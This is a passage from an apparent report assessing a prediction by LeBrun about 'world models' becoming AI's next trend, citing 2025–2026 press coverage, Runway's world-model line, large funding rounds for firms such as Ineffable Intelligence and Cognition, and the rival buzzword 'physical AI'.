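The fashion for world models also began before LeBrun's prediction. Axios' *AI's next act* (2025) called them the new frontier in AI in November. A month later, Tech Brew's *Why is everyone in AI talking about world models?* (2025) reported that Runway, known for its video tools for Hollywood, had started a line of world models for robotics companies and game makers. Runway's move doesn't support LeBrun's prediction because it came three months earlier.

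The second half of the test went against him, because AI companies raised large sums without presenting themselves as world-model companies. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April to build AI that learns from experience, and Mirendil raised its first $200 million in June for AI research. After the deadline, Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion by promising to make AI cheaper to train, and Cognition raised $3 billion for programming tools.

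"Physical AI" also competed with "world model" as a buzzword. Fortune (2026) called it one in June, and KSL used it in its headline when AMD bought World Labs.
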